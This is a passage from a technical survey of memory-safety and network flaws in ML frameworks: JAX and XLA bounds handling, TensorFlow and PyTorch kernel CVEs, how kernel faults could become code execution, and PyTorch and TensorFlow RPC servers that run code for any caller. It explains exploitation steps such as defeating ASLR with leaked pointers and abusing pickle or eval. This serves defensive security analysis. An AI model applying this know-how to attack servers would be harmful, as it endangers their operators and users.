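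Clamping keeps each access inside its own array, so an attacker who controls an index can't use it to reach another tensor's memory. However, a bad index then produces a wrong value instead of a crash. For example, a language model may have a table of 50,000 rows, one for each token (a word or part of a word). If a faulty data file contains token number 50,003, the default read returns the last row, 49,999, and training continues with the wrong token. A crash would have stopped the run at the bad data, and a NaN would be easier to notice because it usually spreads through later arithmetic.

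Gradients can also be wrong, because the backward pass turns reads into updates and updates into reads. A read at index 12 becomes an update at index 12, which JAX skips, so the last element gets a gradient of zero even though the read returned its value. JAX's developers suggest thinking of out-of-bounds indexing as undefined behaviour, the C++ term for an operation whose result the language doesn't specify.

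A skipped write can also leave old data in an array. `jnp.empty` creates an array for the program to fill. It used to return zeros, but since version 0.11.0, released in July 2026, it has returned uncleared memory, as NumPy's version does, according to JAX's *Change log*. If a write has a bad index, the element it should have filled keeps whatever the memory contained before.

JAX has optional ways to detect bad indices. In `fill` mode, an out-of-bounds read of a floating-point array returns NaN, and the `jax_debug_nans` setting helps find where a NaN first appeared. In 2022, a commenter in the thread that Lightrun reposted recommended `jax.experimental.checkify`, which makes a compiled function return an error value along with its result. Ordinary Python code can then raise the error.

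### Faults in the compiler and its tools

Fixed shapes and clamping protect the loops that XLA generates, but XLA itself is a large C++ program, and so is the code that prepares programs for it. TensorFlow can compile its operators with XLA too, and seven of the more than 400 entries in TensorFlow's advisory list name XLA. By their titles, all seven are crashes:

- null dereferences in `ParallelConcat`, `RandomShuffle` and `BuildXlaCompilationCache`
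- floating point exceptions in `AvgPoolGrad` and, in two entries, `TensorListSplit`
- a segmentation fault, which is the operating system stopping an invalid memory access, in `Bincount`

`Bincount` does the same counting as `SparseBinCount`, but on an ordinary array. Given an array of weights, it adds up the weights for each number instead of counting. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-25675*, the process crashed under XLA if the weights had neither the same shape as the array nor length zero. The shapes are known before the program runs, so a check could have rejected the mismatch then, but only if a developer had written one. The developers fixed the fault in TensorFlow 2.12.0 and 2.11.1. OSV's *CVE-2023-25675* (2023) scores it 7.5, entirely for harm to availability, and rates it as open to attack over a network without an account. The network rating fits only a service that lets strangers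 determine the shape of the weights.

The CVE Program's *CVE-2023-25669* (2023) attributes the crash in `AvgPoolGrad` to a window size or stride (how far the window moves at each step) that isn't positive. Linux reports integer division by zero as a floating point exception, and a stride of zero probably causes one when the code calculates how many windows fit. In a compiled program, XLA gives an implementation-defined value for integer division by zero, so bad data produces another wrong number, but the same division in the C++ code that prepares the program ends the process.

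JAX programs don't use TensorFlow's operators, so these seven faults don't carry over to them. But the faults show that native code around a compiler can have the same missing checks as a kernel. TensorFlow lists worse faults in its other compiler code, including out-of-bounds heap accesses in code built on MLIR, a toolkit for writing compilers, and out-of-bounds writes in Grappler, which rewrites graphs to make them faster.

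TensorFlow's developers write that compiling models through the entry points recommended in XLA's and JAX's documentation "should be safe", but that some of the compiler's testing and debugging tools are not designed for untrusted data. This statement covers only compiling a model, not running it. The developers accept a bug as a vulnerability only if it occurs in a use they describe as safe. A memory fault should therefore qualify if it occurs while compiling through a recommended entry point, but not if triggering it requires a debugging tool and a malicious file.

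### Native libraries, the runtime and shared memory

Compiled programs can use custom calls to run native code that XLA didn't generate. JAX uses them to run established libraries for much of its linear algebra, and users can attach their own C++ or CUDA code the same way. The person who writes the call declares the shape of the output, and XLA allocates memory to match. If the called code writes more data than that memory can hold, neither clamping nor the shape checks can stop it.

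Libraries also need scratch memory, called workspace, and the caller has to provide the right amount. In version 0.9.0, released in January 2026, JAX's developers fixed a wrong workspace size for a matrix factorisation in MAGMA, a linear algebra library for GPUs. Too small a workspace can cause an out-of-bounds write, although JAX's change log has no mention of memory corruption in this case.

The C++ code that connects JAX to Python has also had crashes. JAX programs often keep parameters in nested lists and dictionaries, and a `PyTreeDef` object records the nesting. Each entry in this record has a count of its children, and a dictionary's entry also has a list of keys. JAX didn't check that the count matched the number of keys. A record with inconsistent counts could crash Python while loading or later, when JAX used it to rebuild the containers. Version 0.11.1, from August 2026, raises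 a Python error instead.

Part of this fault was reachable through pickle, but a pickle file can already run code. The fault matters more for programs that accept the same record as a protocol buffer, JAX's other format, which contains data and no function calls. A malformed record could crash those programs.

Frameworks can also share a tensor without copying it, using a standard called DLPack. One library passes a memory address, shape and strides to another, which has to rely on them being correct. If the shape specifies 1,000 elements but the block holds ten, clamping an index to that shape still allows reads far outside the block. TensorFlow's 2020 advisories include memory corruption, a memory leak and undefined behaviour in its function for exporting tensors through DLPack. Since September 2025, JAX's import function has not accepted a bare DLPack capsule, a Python wrapper around the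 tensor's address and description. It requires an array object that can also report which device its memory is on. Since October 2025, JAX has accepted transposed arrays and other unusual layouts, so it depends on the other library for correct strides too.

### JAX's advisory record

JAX has almost no public vulnerability record. In 2026 Snyk, a company that tracks flaws in open-source packages, listed no known security issues for JAX's main package (*jax vulnerabilities*) or for `jaxlib`, the package that contains XLA's native code (*jaxlib vulnerabilities*). The seven XLA advisories come from TensorFlow's developers and concern TensorFlow.

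The lack of recorded vulnerabilities is weak evidence that the code is sound. Snyk also noted that the JAX version released in December 2025 had no security policy like those TensorFlow's and PyTorch's developers publish. TensorFlow's policy covers only repositories in the TensorFlow organisation, and JAX's repository is outside it.

Which flaws get recorded also depends heavily on who looks for them. One researcher, r3pwnx of Qihoo 360's AIVul Team, reported all six of the XLA flaws in TensorFlow's 2023 advisories. Without those reports, the list would have only one XLA flaw, which TensorFlow's developers found themselves.

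JAX's developers also fix native crashes as ordinary bugs. The entry for the `PyTreeDef` crash has an issue number but no CVE number, while TensorFlow's list includes many crashes from malformed arguments. Another of JAX's ordinary changes, not yet released when JAX listed it, makes a web-based debugger accept connections only from the same machine by default, to avoid "inadvertently opening a port to the world".

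JAX probably has fewer memory faults from mismatched arguments, because its shape checks run before any compiled loop does and XLA generates most of those loops. The advisory counts can't confirm this, since they also depend on how hard people have looked for flaws and what each project chooses to publish. A fairer test would run the same fuzzing tools on both frameworks for the same amount of time.

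## From crash to code execution: what a kernel fault is worth

Published advisories use "vulnerability" for outcomes that range from a failed request to an attacker running commands on a server, so the number of advisories for JAX or any other framework is a poor measure of danger. A kernel fault's usefulness to an attacker depends on what it does to the process and who can trigger it. A bad argument to a kernel can have six outcomes, listed here from mildest to worst.

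| Outcome | What the attacker must control | What the victim loses |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | any invalid argument | one call |
| Assertion failure | an argument that fails an internal check | the process and any unsaved work |
| Crash | a value that leads to a zero divisor, a null pointer or an unmapped page | the process and any unsaved work |
| Leak of nearby memory | how far the kernel reads, and a way to get the result back | secrets held by the same process |
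| Controlled write | where the kernel writes, and preferably what | correct data, and perhaps control of the process |
| Code execution | a controlled write, plus the address of something useful to change | everything the process can access |

### How often each outcome occurs

The best breakdown of kernel crashes comes from *IvySyn* (2022), a paper on a fuzzer of the same name. The fuzzer found crashes in 184 of the 1,159 TensorFlow and PyTorch kernels it tested, and for 135 of those it produced a short Python program that reproduced the crash. The paper classifies most of the invalid memory accesses using AddressSanitizer, a debugging tool that checks a program's memory accesses as it runs.

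| What the Python program caused | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion failure | 56 | 0 |
| Arithmetic exception, such as division by zero | 4 | 16 |
| Null dereference | 18 | 10 |
| Invalid read elsewhere in memory | 6 | 16 |
| Invalid write elsewhere in memory | 2 | 3 |
| Invalid access in a GPU kernel, not classified | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 86 | 49 |

In 104 of the 135 cases, an attacker could only stop the process. Another 27 were reads or writes that might lead to something worse, and only five of those were writes. The table lists no assertion failures for PyTorch because its checks raise errors that Python can catch. The developers of the two frameworks assigned 39 CVE numbers as a result of this work, 22 of them for assertion failures.

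The table probably overstates the share of plain crashes, because IvySyn detected a fault only if the process stopped, and a small overrun usually doesn't stop it. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) describes a later fuzzer that varies the parameters of individual operators. The fuzzer found 13 new bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and Baidu's PaddlePaddle, and most were memory errors that didn't cause a crash.

### What a crash costs

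A crash in a researcher's own notebook only wipes the variables in memory and forces a restart, but a crash in a server process can end many people's requests at once. If the server takes two minutes to restart and reload a large model, an attacker can keep it down all day by sending one bad request every two minutes, or 720 requests in total.

A crash does more damage to a long training run. Suppose a job on 1,000 GPUs saves a checkpoint every hour. If one worker process dies, the others can't complete their next all-reduce, so the whole job stops. It loses half an hour of work on average, or 500 GPU-hours. If a file in the training data caused the crash, the job will read that file again after restarting, so someone has to find and remove it before the run can finish.

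The file need not be malicious. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* includes an integer overflow that a Full HD screen recording triggers once it reaches 346 frames, which takes less than 12 seconds at 30 frames a second. Each frame has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels with three colour values apiece, or 6,220,800 numbers. The 346 frames together contain 2,152,396,800 numbers, which exceeds the signed 32-bit integer limit of 2,147,483,647.

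Silent faults can harm a training run more than crashes do. If an overrun on a GPU changes a neighbouring tensor, such as parameters or gradients, the job continues with the damaged values and saves them in its next checkpoint.

### What an out-of-bounds read gives away

An out-of-bounds read leaks data only if the attacker gets the bytes back. Many kernels mix them into a sum, and many services return only a label or a score, so the output reveals very little about them. The read is much more dangerous if the program copies the bytes unchanged into something the attacker can download.

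Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machines, had a flaw that let remote users read the server's memory. According to The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026), a user could upload a model file whose header declared a tensor larger than the file itself. While converting the tensor to a smaller number type, the server relied on the declared size and read past the tensor's data into its own heap. It saved that data in the new model, which the user could have the server send to a machine of their choice. Ollama's developers wrote the conversion code in Go, which normally prevents such reads, but used its `unsafe` package, which bypasses the protection.

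The leaked memory could include passwords for other services, the operator's hidden instructions to the model, and other users' conversations. Ollama's interface doesn't require a login unless the operator adds one, and the security company Cyera, which named the flaw Bleeding Llama, estimated that more than 300,000 servers were affected. Version 0.17.1 fixes it. Ollama runs models and doesn't train them, but the mistake is the same as in many TensorFlow kernels, where the declared shape doesn't match the actual block of memory.

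### Between an out-of-bounds write and code execution

An attacker can use a memory write to take over a process only if the write changes something that determines what the process does next. The usual target is a function pointer, a stored address that the program will later jump to. This is difficult for several reasons.

The target has to be within reach of the out-of-bounds write. A loop that runs past the end of its block overwrites whatever the allocator placed next, which depends on the sizes and order of earlier memory requests. An attacker who can make many requests of chosen sizes has some influence over the layout, and *IvySyn* counts three PyTorch heap writes as critical for this reason. The attack works less well in GPU memory, because a tensor's neighbours there are mostly other tensors.

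The attacker also needs to know a useful address to write. Operating systems load a program's code, libraries and heap at random positions each time it starts, a defence called address space layout randomization (ASLR). A wrong guess normally crashes the process.

A leaked pointer removes most of this protection, because the distances inside a library don't change. If a function sits 5,000 bytes after the start of its library and an attacker learns that it is at address 905,000, the library must start at 900,000, and the attacker can calculate the address of every other function in it. A read fault that reveals a few bytes is therefore much more valuable to an attacker who also has a write fault. VulnCheck, a company that catalogues vulnerabilities and exploits, describes such a read in llama.cpp, an open-source C++ program for running language models. A malformed saved-state file made the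 program copy pointer values into its logs, though the attacker needed write access to the folder where it kept those files.

Control over the written value matters too. A kernel that counts items lets an attacker add 1 at a chosen position, which makes it hard to produce a particular address, while a kernel that copies an array writes the array's exact bytes. Modern systems also block the execution of instructions from memory that holds data, so the attacker has to string together pieces of code already in the program and needs their addresses.

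None of these obstacles is absolute. *Exploiting Blind Memory Corruption in Cloud Services*, by Weems, Scannell and Schiller of Google's cloud vulnerability research team, addresses the hardest case, in which the attacker can't see the server's memory. The three demonstrated a complete attack on Google's own cloud. The paper covers cloud services in general, not deep learning frameworks.

Nobody appears to have published a complete attack that starts from a memory fault in a TensorFlow or PyTorch kernel and ends in code execution. Xiao and colleagues came close in 2017. They described attacks that redirected the execution of voice recognition and image classification programs, and so either compromised the system or made it misrecognise its input. But the flaws they studied include some in the libraries that the frameworks depend on, so their result isn't evidence about kernels specifically.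 *IvySyn* argues that attackers "could" turn the reads and writes it found into control over memory, but the researchers didn't build such an attack.

A more recent search, by Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, reached a similar result. They checked the CVE catalogue for Keras and PyTorch flaws that a malicious model could use to attack the computer running it. (Keras is a model-building library closely tied to TensorFlow.) They found eight, seven in Keras and one in PyTorch, and none was a memory fault in a kernel. This is weak evidence that kernel faults are unexploitable, because an attacker who can supply a model has much easier ways to run code. A kernel fault would matter instead to an attacker who can supply only data.

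### Three faults and who can reach them

Two faults with the same outcome can differ completely in reachability, meaning who can make the faulty code run with harmful values.

`MaxPool3DGradGrad` is a TensorFlow operator that computes second-order gradients of a pooling layer. GCVE (2021) describes a heap overflow in its kernel, CVE-2021-29576. The function that set up the kernel's settings object checked the arguments, but if a check failed, it stopped halfway and left the remaining settings invalid. The kernel didn't test whether the set-up had succeeded, so it continued with the invalid settings.

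As with `AvgPool3DGrad`, the bad combination arises only if someone calls the operator directly. Anyone who can do that can already run any Python code on the machine, so the overflow gives them no new capability. Some kernels are even harder to reach. Of the 32 PyTorch crashes that IvySyn couldn't reproduce from Python, 31 were in kernels that Python programs can't call directly.

`Conv3DTranspose` is a standard layer that turns a coarse 3D volume, such as a map of a scan, into a finer one. GitLab's *CVE-2023-25661* (2023) describes a model with only this layer, which works on expected inputs and which a company could reasonably deploy. If an input has a dimension of size zero, an assertion fails and TensorFlow aborts. The fault is in the kernel for the backward pass of ordinary 3D convolution, which the layer uses because the arithmetic is the same. According to Miggo's *CVE-2023-25661*,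 TensorFlow's developers made the kernel check for zero dimensions and return early, and released the fix in 2.11.1.

The attacker here needs no access to the model or to Python. NVD's *CVE-2023-25661* (2023) lists only one requirement, the ability to provide input to the layer. Whether an outsider has that ability depends on the code in front of the model. A service that resizes every scan to 64 × 64 × 64 never passes on a zero-length dimension, but one that forwards the caller's array unchanged can. An empty volume can also reach the layer during training if the data loader lets it through.

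The clearest case of a fault that needs no model is in llama.cpp, which is software for running models, but a training framework's network services could have the same defect. llama.cpp's optional RPC server lets one machine store tensors and do arithmetic on another. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports a flaw in this server, CVE-2026-137567, which VulnCheck disclosed on November 26, 2026. When a client asks the server to copy one tensor onto another, the server skips its bounds check if the destination has zero elements.

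The exemption lets a client write to an address it chooses, because the client supplies the destination's address and the server copies there even when the tensor has no elements and should take up no memory. The server also has a command that returns the addresses of its buffers, according to the national database's description in ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), so the client can learn the memory layout that randomization should hide. The client probably chooses the bytes too, because the server's job is to store clients' tensors. Nearly all the obstacles that protect a typical kernel are therefore missing, and the server requires no login, so anyone who can connect to it can do this.

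The flaw affects builds b11450 to b12657. Build b12658, released two days before the disclosure, fixes it. As of late November, nobody had reported an attack or published a working exploit. The project's documentation already called the server "fragile and insecure" and advised against running it on an open network.

Flaws in the same server can be equally reachable but have different outcomes. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159* describes an earlier flaw in which the programmers had again exempted a special value, so that a tensor whose buffer field was 0 skipped all bounds checks. Together with leaked pointers, this let an attacker with only a connection to the server read and write arbitrary memory and run code. In CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-86317* (2026), a malformed tensor size sent to the server only triggers an assertion failure.

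### Why the scores mislead

Readers deciding which of these faults to fix first will usually look at the CVSS scores, but `MaxPool3DGradGrad` has two official scores that disagree. One comes from the advisory that TensorFlow's developers published through GitHub, and the other from NVD. GCVE lists both sets of ratings. The CVSS 3.1 formula adds a part for how easy the attack is to a part for how much harm it does, and rounds up.

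| | TensorFlow's advisory | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker must be | on the machine | on the machine |
| Account needed | ordinary | ordinary |
| Difficulty | high | low |
| Harm to secrecy | none | high |
| Harm to integrity | none | high |
| Harm to availability | low | high |
| Ease of attack | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Harm | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| Score | 2.5 (low) | 7.8 (high) |

The harm ratings account for about 4.5 of the 5.3 points between the scores. NVD's analysts seem to have assumed the worst that a heap overflow could do. TensorFlow's developers rated it as a possible crash, which is probably too mild for a fault that can corrupt memory. Neither rating reflects that the attacker gains nothing, because the formula includes what account he needs but not whether he could already run code.

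Readers may see only one of the two scores. OSV's *CVE-2021-29576* (2021) shows 7.8, while Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2021-29576* shows 2.5 as the version 3 score. A company that repairs only high-severity flaws would therefore treat the same fault as urgent or ignore it, depending on which database its software uses. Arch Linux's *CVE-2021-29576 log* classifies the flaw as arbitrary code execution, not remote, with low severity. This description is the most useful of these because it separates the possible outcome from the chance that anyone will achieve it.

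NVD and the advisory give the `Conv3DTranspose` fault the same score, which MITRE's *Denial of Service in TensorFlow* (2023) lists as 6.5, for a network attack that harms only availability. NVD therefore ranks the pooling fault, which gives its user nothing, above a fault that an outsider might trigger through a normal model, while TensorFlow ranks them the other way round. The 6.5 also assumes a network service. For someone who uses the layer only on her own scans, the fault is a bug she can avoid by dropping empty files.

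Scores also differ between reports of the same underlying problem, such as vLLM's failure to check the sparse tensors that users send. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) scores the original flaw 8.8, assuming that the attacker has an account and could crash the server or read or alter its data. NVD's analysts scored the 2026 follow-up 7.5 because they rated it as needing no account and harming only availability, although its description still mentions possible memory corruption.

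The reports also disagree about whether an attacker needs an account. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* calls the route "unauthenticated" and gives that as one reason for rating the flaw important rather than moderate. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026) says anyone with access to the interface can exploit the flaw. Who has access depends on how each operator has set up the server, which no single score can reflect.

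The score also depends on the version of the formula. The November flaw in llama.cpp's RPC server scores 9.8 in Faisal's report and 9.3 in ThreatRoundup's entry, which uses the newer version 4.0. The assertion failure in the same server scores 5.0 under version 2 ratings that count the crash as a partial loss of availability. The `Conv3DTranspose` flaw also ends in an assertion failure, but its version 3.1 ratings count the loss as high. The 9.8 applies only to machines that run the RPC server, so someone who uses llama.cpp on a single computer and has never started that server can't be attacked through this flaw.

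## Remote procedure calls that run code for any caller

The flaw in llama.cpp's RPC server was a programming mistake, and a new build fixed it. PyTorch and TensorFlow also have network layers that let one machine run code on another, but this is by design. Researchers have nonetheless reported PyTorch's layer as a critical vulnerability at least three times. Two of those reports no longer have CVE numbers, and the third is still in the catalogue, labelled "disputed".

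### What an RPC layer is for

Data parallelism suits jobs in which every process runs the same operations in the same order. Some jobs don't fit that pattern, such as training a recommendation model, which may keep a table with a row of numbers for every user or product. *PyTorch RPC* (Li, Damania and colleagues, 2023) describes the design of PyTorch's remote procedure call (RPC) layer and reports tests of it on a table of 20 million rows. At 512 four-byte numbers per row, the table takes up about 41 GB, more memory than any GPU in the tests had. Data parallelism puts a copy on every GPU, so it ran out of memory. With RPC, one server process holds the table, and the workers call functions on that server to fetch and update the rows they need.

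The basic function is `rpc_sync`. The caller passes it the name of a worker, a function and its arguments, then waits for the result, by default for up to 60 seconds. Another function leaves the result on the remote machine and returns only a reference to it. PyTorch's `RemoteModule` class places part of a model on another machine and lets the script use it as if it were local.

Li and colleagues found that PyTorch RPC moved tensors up to 12 times faster than gRPC, Google's general-purpose RPC framework, over the same kind of connection. It also needed fewer than ten lines of communication code, against about 100 for gRPC. This difference affects security because a gRPC programmer defines in advance which messages the server accepts and writes the code that handles them, whereas in PyTorch RPC the caller picks which function the receiving machine runs, with no such definitions on the receiving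 side.

### One call from start to finish

Each process first calls `init_rpc`, which finds the other processes by rendezvous and prepares it to send and receive calls. In an example from PyTorch's manual page for the layer, *Distributed RPC Framework* (2019), worker 0 calls Python's `min` function on worker 1 with the numbers 1 and 2. The source file *internal.py* in PyTorch 2.6.0 contains the code that packs and unpacks such a call.

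1. Worker 0 puts the function and its arguments into a record called `PythonUDF` (UDF stands for user-defined function).
2. It serializes the record, which means turning it into a string of bytes, using pickle. For a function, pickle writes down only the name and the module that contains it, not the code. Any tensors go into a separate table so that they can travel by a faster route.
3. TensorPipe, the library that carries the messages, sends everything to worker 1.
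4. Worker 1 rebuilds the record with Python's ordinary pickle loader, which finds `min` in worker 1's own copy of Python.
5. Worker 1 calls the function with the arguments and returns the result, 1. If the function fails, worker 0 gets the error message instead.

Before the call in step 5, the code tests only whether the function lookup failed. It has no list of permitted functions and does not identify the sender.

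A caller can therefore name any function that worker 1's Python can find, including `eval`, which runs text as code and is in the same built-in module as `min`. Pickle's loader can also call functions while it rebuilds an object, so a caller's code can run in step 4, before there is a function to check. A list of permitted functions in step 5 would not prevent this unless the developers also restricted the loader.

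Li and colleagues present applications' ability to "run arbitrary user functions remotely" as a feature. SSH, the standard tool for logging in to a remote machine, also runs whatever command the caller sends, but few people would call that a flaw, because SSH first verifies the caller's identity.

PyTorch RPC doesn't authenticate callers. The manual lists options for the TensorPipe backend that set the number of threads, the timeout, the start-up address and the choice of GPUs, but none for a password, a certificate or a list of permitted callers. PyTorch's developers write in their security policy that the distributed features accept connections from anywhere and "execute the workload sent without performing any checks". Anyone with access to the network can therefore run code with the privileges of the user who started PyTorch.

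### TensorFlow's server

TensorFlow's counterpart is `tf.train.Server`, which lets one process use the processors of another machine. The client sends the server a graph of operations, and the server runs it and returns the result.

A TensorFlow server uses gRPC, so its programmers defined the accepted messages in advance, but one of those messages is a request to run a graph. Leaving Python functions out of the message protects the server very little, because some TensorFlow operations read and write files. A client can send a graph that returns the contents of any file the server's user can read.

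The warning in TensorFlow's policy is almost identical in wording to PyTorch's. The server is for "internal communication only" and runs the graphs it receives without checks. The policy also covers installations shared by several customers or teams, where a malicious user could send graphs that run under someone else's identity. The developers leave it to operators to keep users apart and don't count a failure to do so as a vulnerability in TensorFlow.

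Suppose 200 students have accounts on a university cluster, and one of them starts a `tf.train.Server`. The university's firewall may block connections from the internet, but if the cluster's machines can connect to each other, any of the other 199 students can send her server a graph and read files that the operating system would otherwise stop them from reading. The same is true if she uses PyTorch RPC. Running either one on an internal network is safe only if she trusts everyone who has access to that network.

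### CVE-2024-5480

A researcher submitted the best-known complaint about this design on April 12, 2024, to Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software. Arghire describes the researcher's argument in *Critical PyTorch Vulnerability Can Lead to Sensitive AI Data Theft*, a news report from that June. In distributed training, worker nodes send functions to the master node, which coordinates the job. The master runs them without restriction, so a worker can make it run `eval`. The researcher received $1,500.

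Huntr published CVE-2024-5480 on June 6, 2024. OpenCVE's log of changes to the entry, *CVE-2024-5480* (2024), shows an original severity score of 10.0, the maximum. The score was based on a network attack that needs no account or user action and does high harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. It also included the assumption that the damage would spread beyond the vulnerable software, without which the score would have been 9.8.

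The CVE description named only versions before 2.2.2 as affected, which implied that 2.2.2 contained a fix. Salvatore Bonaccorso of the Linux distribution Debian opened a bug of "grave" severity on June 11, but wrote in *Bug#1072969* (2024) that he couldn't see where PyTorch's developers had fixed anything. He advised, "do not trust CVE descriptions". The security company AhnLab nevertheless told readers in its *PyTorch’s torch.distributed.rpc framework security update advisory* that an update resolved the problem. Version 2.6.0, released months later, still rebuilds the record with the ordinary loader and calls whatever function it finds.

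The description's other weakness was that its attacker was a worker node sending a function to its master. In most training jobs, one person starts the master and the workers from the same account, so whoever controls a worker already has the same access as the master. A stranger who connects to the port gains far more.

PyTorch's developers disputed the report, and their policy already described the behaviour. On October 1, Bonaccorso closed Debian's bug as a "non-issue" and hoped that the CVE would be rejected too. Huntr rejected it the next day, 118 days after publishing it. NVD's current one-sentence description gives no reason for the rejection. Fedora's own bug, opened at high severity in June, was closed as "not a bug" on October 20 (Benatto, 2024, *CVE-2024-5480 python-torch*).

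### Two more reports of the same behaviour

Twenty-seven days after Huntr's rejection, MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the CVE catalogue, published CVE-2024-48063. Its original one-sentence description attributed "Deserialization RCE" (remote code execution while rebuilding objects) to `RemoteModule` in versions up to 2.4.1. `RemoteModule` works through RPC calls, so this was a new route to the same design. Three days later, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-48063* (2024), MITRE added a note that multiple parties disputed the entry because the behaviour was intended. MITRE's *CVE-2024-48063* (2024) has the status "published" and the tag "disputed", and a copy that OSV last modified in August 2026 still has the dispute flag.

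On March 20, 2025, Huntr published another report, CVE-2024-7804, about step 4 of the call, where `internal.py` rebuilds the `PythonUDF` record without any security check. Huntr had reserved the number in August 2024, before it rejected CVE-2024-5480, but published the report more than five months after that rejection. GitHub's advisory database listed it as GHSA-4vmg-rw8f-92f9 and rated it critical. Huntr rejected the CVE on April 1, 2025, and GitHub withdrew its advisory the next day. The reason given in GitHub's *Withdrawn Advisory* (2025) is that the text "describes known functionality of PyTorch".

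| | CVE-2024-5480 | CVE-2024-48063 | CVE-2024-7804 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued by | Huntr | MITRE | Huntr |
| Published | June 6, 2024 | October 29, 2024 | March 20, 2025 |
| Complaint | the caller can choose any function | code can run while `RemoteModule` data is rebuilt | code can run while a call is rebuilt |
| Score | 10.0 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Outcome | rejected October 2, 2024 | published, "disputed" | rejected April 1, 2025 |

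The outcomes differ because the organisation that issued each number decides whether to reject it, not because of the technical content. Huntr withdrew both of its entries, while MITRE kept its own with a note. Debian's developers suggested that MITRE reject its entry, citing the earlier case, and in Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* they call it a "non issue" of "unimportant" urgency.

### What users saw in their scanners

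Many companies learn about vulnerabilities from scanners that compare a project's installed packages with databases of known flaws. These scanners can detect that PyTorch is installed, but usually not whether the project ever calls `init_rpc`. If it doesn't, no RPC port opens for a stranger to connect to.

In *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, a user reports that Black Duck, a commercial scanner, flagged PyTorch 2.2.2 for CVE-2024-5480 in a project built on pre-trained models. The warning remained after the user upgraded to 2.4.1. PyTorch developers replied that the CVE had been rejected and that the risk applied only to programs that use the distributed features, which should run in a trusted environment. The user passed this on, and the team responsible for the scanner removed the flag.

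Other databases have handled the entries inconsistently. Snyk (2024) added a note that CVE-2024-5480 "was deemed not a vulnerability", but left the older text below it, which still describes PyTorch as vulnerable. In April 2026, eighteen months after the rejection, Checkmarx's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in a Command ('Command Injection')* still listed the CVE with a severity score of 10 out of 10.

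Databases list different affected versions for CVE-2024-48063. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024) lists 2.5.0 as the fixed version, probably because the description stops at 2.4.1 and 2.5.0 was the next release. Debian's table marks 2.6.0 as vulnerable and lists no fixed version. A company that upgrades from 2.4.1 to 2.5.0 may stop getting warnings even though an RPC worker will still run code for anyone who can connect. SentinelOne's *CVE-2024-48063* is more useful. It says no patch exists because the behaviour is intended, and advises operators to find their exposed RPC endpoints and restrict them with firewall rules.

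### Documented behaviour or dangerous default

PyTorch's developers have a strong argument against the CVE entries as written. The RPC layer exists to run the caller's functions, so a patch that prevented this would remove the feature. The policy also describes the risk more bluntly than the CVE entries do. The behaviour does no harm to someone who trains on an isolated machine, or on a private network that only she can use, so a severity score of 10 wastes her time.

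The case against the design is that a programmer who follows the manual's example gets two processes that accept calls from anyone who can reach them, and has no setting to change that. The security policy explains the danger, but the two warnings at the top of the RPC manual page are about the package's maintenance status and its incomplete GPU support. One wrong firewall rule, or a machine with a second connection to the internet, is enough to expose the job. Attackers have taken over exposed clusters that run Ray, another framework that executes submitted code by design.

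The designers also tested PyTorch RPC beyond what most people would call internal communication. In federated learning, organisations such as hospitals or banks train a model together without handing over their data. Li and colleagues built PyTorch RPC into FedML, a federated learning framework, and measured it with the participants' data in several separate Amazon cloud accounts. Each exchange took less than one second with PyTorch RPC, compared with more than three with gRPC. The paper reports that FedML also supports secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that hides each participant's contribution from the others. But if one hospital's machine accepts RPC calls from another's, the second hospital could skip the cryptography and run a function that reads the first one's records. Participants who don't trust each other with data would need protection that the RPC layer doesn't provide.

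Both policies cite performance as the reason for leaving out protection, but that is a better argument against encryption than against authentication. Encryption adds work to every message, and training jobs send a lot of data. A login could happen once, when two machines connect. TensorPipe opens a connection between two workers only when they need one, so a job with 16 workers would have at most 120 pairs to check. A login alone would stop a stranger who connects, but not someone who can intercept traffic.

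The CVE system fits this disagreement poorly, as the llama.cpp flaw illustrates. That server's documentation also warned against open networks, but its CVE entry stands. Two of the three PyTorch entries were rejected, even though a stranger who can reach an RPC worker can run code with less effort. The difference is that llama.cpp's developers didn't intend the flaw. CVE entries work well for a fault that a new version removes, but PyTorch's behaviour is the same in every version and is dangerous only to some users. Rejecting the entries spared many people a false alarm, but a scanner that relies on the catalogue gives less warning to someone whose RPC port is open to the internet.

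### Where the two projects stand in 2026

Neither project has added authentication. A copy of TensorFlow's policy from June 2026 still describes the server as unencrypted and open to connections from anywhere, and PyTorch's manual page, last updated in May 2026, lists no option for identifying callers.

PyTorch's developers have stopped expanding RPC. In the manual for version 2.8, they still promised to address the gaps in GPU support "in future releases". By version 2.9.1 they had removed that promise, and PyTorch's *Distributed RPC Framework* described the programming interface as "stable and in maintenance mode". PyTorch (2026) announced version 2.14 on September 2, and the distributed features among its highlights concern collective communication and recovery from failed machines.

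TensorPipe is still PyTorch's default, and only built-in, RPC backend. In October 2024 a Debian developer asked for its removal from the distribution because, according to Debian's *Bug#1085863* (2024), TensorPipe's own developers had deprecated it. Debian had already built PyTorch without TensorPipe, but then found that Python could fail to import PyTorch if the library was missing while the other distributed features were on. Debian's change log records TensorPipe's return on October 24.

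PyTorch and TensorFlow are therefore unlikely to add a login system, so operators have to control access from outside the framework. A firewall around the whole cluster keeps strangers out. If other people have accounts on the cluster, each job also needs its own isolated network, because both frameworks treat a request from a colleague's machine like one from the job's own workers.

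## Rendezvous and collective communication without authentication

A training job that never uses RPC still opens network ports so its workers can find one another and exchange gradients. PyTorch's security policy warns that anyone on the network can run code through these ports, as well as through RPC. Whether that is true of these ports depends on what the job does with the bytes it receives.

### From one address to a connected job

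Suppose a job uses four machines with eight GPUs each and runs one worker process per GPU. Each worker has a rank, a number from 0 to 31. PyTorch's manual page *Distributed communication package* (2017) covers the default way to start such a job.

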